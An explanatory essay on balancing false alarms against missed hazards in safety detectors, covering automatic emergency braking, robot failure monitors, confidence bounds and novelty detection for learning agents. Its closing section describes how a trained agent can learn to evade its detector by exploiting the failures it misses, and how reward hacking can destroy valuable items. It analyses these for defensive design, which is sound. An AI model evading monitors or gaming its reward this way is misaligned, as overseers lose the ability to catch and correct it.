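Engineers trying to reduce a detector's false alarms usually have plenty of false alarms to study but very few real hazards. So they can easily measure how many false alarms a less sensitive detector avoids, but not how many real hazards it misses. Uber reported no increase in false braking after its changes, and complaints about Teslas fell after two software updates, but neither result included a count of missed hazards.

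### Find the cause first

The safest way to remove a false alarm is to correct the error that causes it, because this can be done without making the detector less sensitive to real hazards. After the crash, Uber dealt with radar interference this way, changing its own radars' frequency instead of leaving Volvo's emergency braking off.

To find such causes, engineers can collect a sample of false alarms, sort them by what set them off, and start with the most common trigger. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) describes a braking rule for simulated driving that was tested on recordings of earlier runs. The first version braked at least one second before impact in 38 of 41 front collisions, but it also braked in 29 of 46 runs without a collision. Most of these false alarms came from cars parked along the kerb. The software drew a rectangle around each car in the camera image,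 and when a parked car appeared at an angle, the rectangle's lower corners stuck out past the wheels and into the planned path.

A higher braking threshold would have hidden some of these errors, but it would also have delayed braking for real obstacles. Narrowing the bottom of the rectangle instead corrects the measurement. The replay results are only a rough guide to performance on the road, because the developers tuned the rule on the same scenes and the simulated braking could not change the recorded car's motion.

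### Record what the filter holds back

If a hazard disappeared during Uber's one-second hold, the car drove on. Some of those hazards would have been software errors, and others could have been people who stepped back in time. To tell them apart, engineers need to log every suppressed alarm with its score, the car's speed and several seconds of sensor data from before and after. Reviewers can then label each alarm as real or false.

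A carmaker can check a new system for false alarms before letting it control the brakes. *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (2026) describes an emergency braking system that ran in "shadow mode" for its first 10 million kilometres. It recorded each decision to brake without acting on it, and experts reviewed and double-checked every one. Shadow mode also makes the labelling of false alarms more reliable, because once a car has braked, nobody can observe whether it would have crashed otherwise.

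According to *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025), test engineers often classify braking events by human judgement, which becomes impractical for more frequent events, such as predicted collisions that don't lead to braking. A team with thousands of suppressed alarms could review all those with the highest scores and a random sample of the rest.

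A log of suppressed alarms can't include hazards that the software never recognised. In Tempe, such a log would have contained nothing about Herzberg until 1.2 seconds before impact.

### Measure misses directly

To count missed detections, engineers need hazards identified independently of the detector, such as crashes, near misses, hard braking by a human driver, or obstacles staged on a test track. They can replay the sensor data through the detector, or run the detector without control of the brakes while a person drives, and check whether it responds in time. Uber replayed the data from the Tempe crash, but one crash is too small a sample to show how often a detector misses hazards.

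*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) uses simulation to test a last-resort brake that waits for several consecutive sensor scans before responding. When another road user crossed the car's route, the system braked unnecessarily in 799 of 71,497 harmless trials, or 1.1%. It braked in only 26,276 of the 34,663 collisions that it could have avoided, missing almost a quarter. Its designers accept this because they expect the main driving system to handle anything that stays visible for several scans. This arrangement, much like Uber's reliance on its operator, works only if the other safeguard works.

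When the vehicle ahead braked, the same system missed 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions. But the simulation included only 18 harmless trials of this type, and the system braked in four of them, so the actual false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 48%.

Simulation can also test whether braking in response to an alarm prevents a collision. *Dual Stress* (2026) reran 85 simulated collisions with full braking from the moment its monitor raised an alarm, and the vehicle avoided 82. The researchers have not yet compared this with braking at times when no alarm sounded, which might also have prevented some of the collisions.

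### Why rare misses are hard to rule out

Suppose a detector misses a fraction *q* of real hazards. The chance that it catches all of *n* independent hazards is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Even with no misses in the test, *q* could be above zero, so engineers look for the largest value that would still give a perfect result 5% of the time:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

When *q* is small, the left side is close to e⁻ⁿᑫ. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the upper bound, at 95% confidence, is:

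q ≈ 3/n

This is often called the rule of three. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, states it for *n* above 30 and recommends it to surgeons as a reminder that a complication they have never seen may still happen.

A detector that catches all 300 hazards in a test could therefore still miss 1% of hazards overall. To show that it misses fewer than one in 1,000, engineers would need it to catch about 3,000 in a row. The hypothetical car in the earlier example meets one real emergency every 1,000 hours, so it would have to drive for about three million hours to meet that many.

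False alarms accumulate much faster. The same car brakes for nothing 36 times per 1,000 hours, so its engineers would have 100 false alarms to study after about 2,800 hours. By then the car would have met about three real emergencies. Even if it had responded correctly to all three, its true miss rate could be as high as 63%. (This figure comes from the exact equation because the approximation is inaccurate for so few hazards.) A team that judges a new threshold on this evidence will clearly see that false alarms have fallen, but probably won't notice if the car also misses more real emergencies.

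The rule also applies to the log of suppressed alarms. If reviewers check a random 300 of its 10,000 alarms and find no real hazards, up to about 1% of the log, or 100 alarms, could still be real hazards.

The hazards must be independent and resemble those the system will encounter later. Replaying one crash 3,000 times with slightly different walking speeds doesn't provide 3,000 independent tests. Samples in robotics are often much smaller. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses ten failed runs of each type to test a detector on a real robot. A detector that caught all ten could still miss up to 26% of such failures.

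### Loosen suppression in steps, and retest it

Removing a delay in steps, as Uber did with its one-second hold, makes it easier to see what each change does. If engineers cut a hold from 1 second to 0.75 seconds, the only additional alarms that get through are those lasting between 0.75 and 1 second. They can use a log of suppressed alarms to estimate how many of these there will be, and how many will be real, before they change the hold on the road.

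Each result applies only to the conditions of the test, which in Uber's case meant speeds up to 25 mph. Higher speeds, bad weather, new routes and software changes can make an old threshold unsuitable.

Recent work on robots shows how far a monitor's false alarm rate can exceed the intended rate. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) set thresholds for several failure monitors to raise false alarms in 5% of successful runs. On new runs, a simple monitor measuring how long a robot arm had gone without moving much raised false alarms in about 7%. A more complex monitor, which used the internal activity of the robot's control program, averaged 26.5% on tasks it had not been set up for.

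Many robot monitors use a statistical method called conformal prediction to set the threshold from the scores of successful runs. The surgical detector, for instance, uses the highest score from 19 successes. If a twentieth success comes from the same conditions, it has a one in 20 chance of scoring highest, which gives the target false-alarm rate of 5%. But as *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) points out, this rate is guaranteed only if the earlier and later runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new task or a change of lighting can break this condition. The method also controls only false alarms and, as *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) acknowledges, does not guarantee the detection of failures.

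A threshold that adjusts itself can rise too high and miss real failures. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that predicts when a robot will fail at a task. Their target was false alarms in 10% of successful runs. In one set of simulated tasks, adjusting the threshold only after successful runs led to false alarms in 8.2% of those runs and caught 94% of failures. Adjusting it after every run reduced false alarms to 0.5% but caught only 29% of failures.

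Adjusting the threshold after every run means that even a correct alarm raises it. This rule pushes alarms toward 10% of all runs, so if a third of runs fail, there are too few alarms to catch even a third of the failures. An operator who lowers a detector's sensitivity because it goes off too often, without checking which alarms were real, makes the same mistake.

Sometimes no threshold will work, because moving it doesn't change how the monitor ranks failures against successes. Jadhav and colleagues also replayed 434 recorded runs of real robot arms. On its original task, a monitor scored 0.62 for ranking failures above successes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same monitor, unchanged, scored 0.54 after a switch to another task or version of the control program.

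### Respond in stages and keep the evidence

Uber's software waited silently for a second. It could instead have sounded an alert at once, braked lightly while it checked the hazard, and braked hard if the hazard remained.

Suppose a car is travelling at 45 mph, or 20 metres per second, when it detects an obstacle 50 metres ahead. If it waits a second before braking, it has 30 metres left and must slow at 6.7 metres per second squared to stop in time. If it brakes at 2 metres per second squared during that second, it has 31 metres left, is travelling at 18 metres per second, and must then slow at only 5.2 metres per second squared. If the obstacle turns out not to exist, the car has slowed by about 4.5 mph. The alert needs its own threshold, because drivers may stop responding if it sounds too often.

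Filters also work better if they keep earlier evidence about an object when the software reclassifies it. Uber's software discarded that evidence whenever it changed Herzberg's label. In the simulations reported in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the software stopped detecting the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds and treated it as a new object when it reappeared. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of the highway runs ended in a collision.

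A filter that requires consecutive detections has the same weakness, because a single missed reading restarts the count. If a detector recognises a real hazard in 80% of its readings, independently of one another, it has only a 21% chance of recognising the hazard ten times in a row within 15 readings, but a 94% chance of recognising it at least ten times in total. Requiring ten detections in total is a looser rule, but it would still almost never respond to a harmless object that triggered 5% of readings at random. Neither rule prevents false alarms caused by an error that persists from one reading to the next.

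The software also needs a cautious default for objects it can't identify. Uber's software treated everything in its "other" class as stationary. It could instead have used each object's measured movement to predict its path, and allowed for any plausible speed until it had a measurement. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second can reach the car's lane from three metres away in two seconds. This default will produce more false alarms, which is another reason to begin with a mild response.

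### A novelty detector for a learning agent

The same practices apply to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Designers may write the reward as a formula or train a model to predict people's ratings. Either way, they can check the reward only in situations they have thought of or collected data on. A novelty detector flags situations unlike those, so the agent can stop and ask a person instead of pursuing a reward that may no longer match what people want.

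An imaginary robot cleans offices at night and earns a point for each piece of paper it puts in the bin. In the offices where it trained, all the paper on the floor was rubbish. Every second, the robot predicts its next camera image and compares it with the actual image. Its novelty score is the prediction error divided by the usual error in familiar offices, so an ordinary scene scores about 1. If the score exceeds 3, the robot stops and asks for help.

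Headlights sweeping through a window and a broken screen flickering at random both cause false alarms. The robot can't predict either, so both score highly even though they have nothing to do with paper. The operator, tired of the interruptions, considers raising the threshold to 6 or making the robot wait until the score has stayed above 3 for ten seconds.

One night, an employee leaves the pages of a contract spread out on the floor. This scene scores 4, and the robot needs eight seconds to gather and bin the pages.

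| Scene | Score | Duration | Threshold of 3 | Threshold of 6 | Above 3 for ten seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary floor | 1 | All night | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Headlights | 5 | 2 seconds | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Broken screen | 5 | All night | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| Contract on the floor | 4 | 8 seconds | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm |

Either change lets the robot destroy the contract and earn a point for every page. No single threshold can flag the dangerous scene without also flagging the harmless ones, because the harmless scenes score higher. The score measures how surprising a scene is, not how much damage the robot could do by following its reward.

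A better solution is to estimate how unpredictable each part of the image normally is and divide the error by that. The screen's score then falls back to about 1, while the contract's stays at 4. The operator can also have the robot set unfamiliar paper aside and keep cleaning until someone answers. To measure misses, the operator can leave fake contracts on the floor and count how many the robot throws away without asking. If it missed none of thirty different ones, the upper bound on its miss rate would be about 10%.

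If the operator uses a delay, it should be shorter than the time the robot needs to do harm. The agent in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) declares a novelty after two events in a row break the rules it has learned. Its designers tried several thresholds and chose two events as a compromise between false alarms and missed novelties.

The robot could also go wrong in a familiar office. If the company decides to keep used paper for its records, the floor looks the same, but the robot's reward is now wrong. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes detectors for such agents that look for two types of change, those in what the agent observes, such as night replacing day, and those in how its surroundings behave, such as tyres losing grip. A change in what people want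 may involve neither type.

### Recent measurements

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compares 15 detectors in six simulated environments, including a lunar lander, a walking humanoid and a simple video game. The researchers trained ten agents in each environment and then introduced four types of fault: noisy sensor readings, missing readings, a sudden shift in all readings, and a stuck actuator.

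The researchers set most thresholds so that about 5% of fault-free steps would raise an alarm. At that rate, the cleaning robot, which takes one reading a second, would raise about 1,440 false alarms in an eight-hour night. To catch 95% of the steps affected by a fault, the best detector would have to raise an alarm on 12.8% of harmless steps, and the worst on 82.9%.

The study also compared suppressing noise with correcting its cause. Averaging the best detector's score over 20 steps improved its ranking of faulty steps above harmless ones from 0.929 to 0.969, but increased the delay before an alarm from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. Scores tend to drift during a run even when nothing is wrong. Correcting for this drift improved the ranking by only 0.009, but alarms came about 16 steps sooner.

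None of the 15 detectors takes the agent's reward as input, so their scores stayed the same when Mittag and colleagues changed only the reward. A separate detector that does use the reward detected the change. Such a detector would not help the cleaning robot, because the robot would still receive its usual point for each page after the company changed its policy.

In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) built a monitor to flag moments when a lidar system has missed at least one road user within 50 metres ahead. They tested it on 6,019 frames of recorded driving, 15% of which contained such a miss. When set to catch half of those frames, the monitor also raised false alarms on 24% of the others. When set to catch 90%, it raised them on 64%, so only about one alarm in five was real. That is too many false alarms for the monitor to trigger braking, though it might help engineers choose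 recordings to review. The lidar system's own confidence predicted misses worse than chance, probably because crowded scenes contain both more objects to miss and more that the system recognises easily.

Filtering can greatly reduce false alarm rates. *LSRE* (2025) describes a risk monitor that raised false alarms on 8.29% of frames in 30 minutes of normal simulated driving. A filter that steadied the monitor's output cut this to 0.98%, which reduced the total alarm time from about two and a half minutes to about 18 seconds. But the test drives contained no hazards, so they can't show whether the filter also delayed real warnings.

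Published rates are also hard to compare because researchers count different things. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) evaluates an alarm that predicts when a driver will take over from driver assistance. At the same setting, the alarm's false-alarm rate is 5.3% if counted per short interval and 10.0% if counted per longer window. Drivers would probably care more about false alarms per hour, the measure used in *BATON* (2026). At one false alarm per hour, its best models predicted only about 2% to 28% of handovers between driver and automation, depending on the task.

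### Where the comparison with braking fails

A car that brakes hard on a false alarm may injure its passengers or cause a crash behind it. A cleaning robot can usually stop and wait, so its detector can often be more sensitive than a car's.

Pausing can still do more harm than good, as Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues show in simulations where each alarm made a robot abandon its attempt, reset and start again. For one of the robot control programs they tested, stopping a failing attempt early saved an average of 87 steps, equivalent to about 0.09 of a reset. Stopping an attempt that would have succeeded lost the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, nearly 14 times as much. Since only 14% of attempts failed, the monitor had to keep false alarms below about 1% to be worth using, but its actual rate was 7.25%. Even if a detector recognised every failure immediately, its false-alarm rate would have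 to stay below 2.0% to 3.3% for the two programs in the main tests.

Those limits depend heavily on how much harm a failure does. Every failure in the simulations was a robot running out of time, so an early stop saved only time. If a failure could destroy a contract or injure someone, many more false alarms would be acceptable. The limits also depend on the response to an alarm. When an alarm triggered a short recovery movement instead of a reset, the overhead fell by a factor of between 3 and 13, although the monitors still showed no clear benefit in the main tests. Some agents, such as one flying an aircraft, can't safely pause at all.

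The other difference is that an agent may learn to get around its detector, whereas pedestrians don't choose where to cross by looking for gaps in a car's software. If an agent loses reward whenever it triggers an alarm, training will favour behaviour that earns reward without triggering one, even if the agent doesn't understand the detector.

Suppose there are 1,000 ways for an agent to earn reward by doing something its designers don't want, and the detector catches 990 of them. In a random test, it misses 1%. During training, the agent earns nothing from the 990 because the detector stops them, but it earns the full reward from the other ten. It will tend to repeat those ten, and by the end they could make up nearly all of its unwanted behaviour. The rule of three doesn't hold here, because training changes which hazards occur and they no longer resemble the ones in the test. Mittag and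 colleagues stopped training their agents before they set up the detectors, so their results don't cover an agent that keeps learning.

An agent may learn to avoid alarms even without an explicit penalty for them. In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025), an alarm ends the run early. An agent that continued to learn under this rule would lose the rest of the run's reward each time. Designers can reduce this incentive by running the detector silently during training, or by not training the agent on interrupted runs. They also need to retest the detector on the agent's latest behaviour, starting with runs that earned unusually high rewards and raised no alarm.
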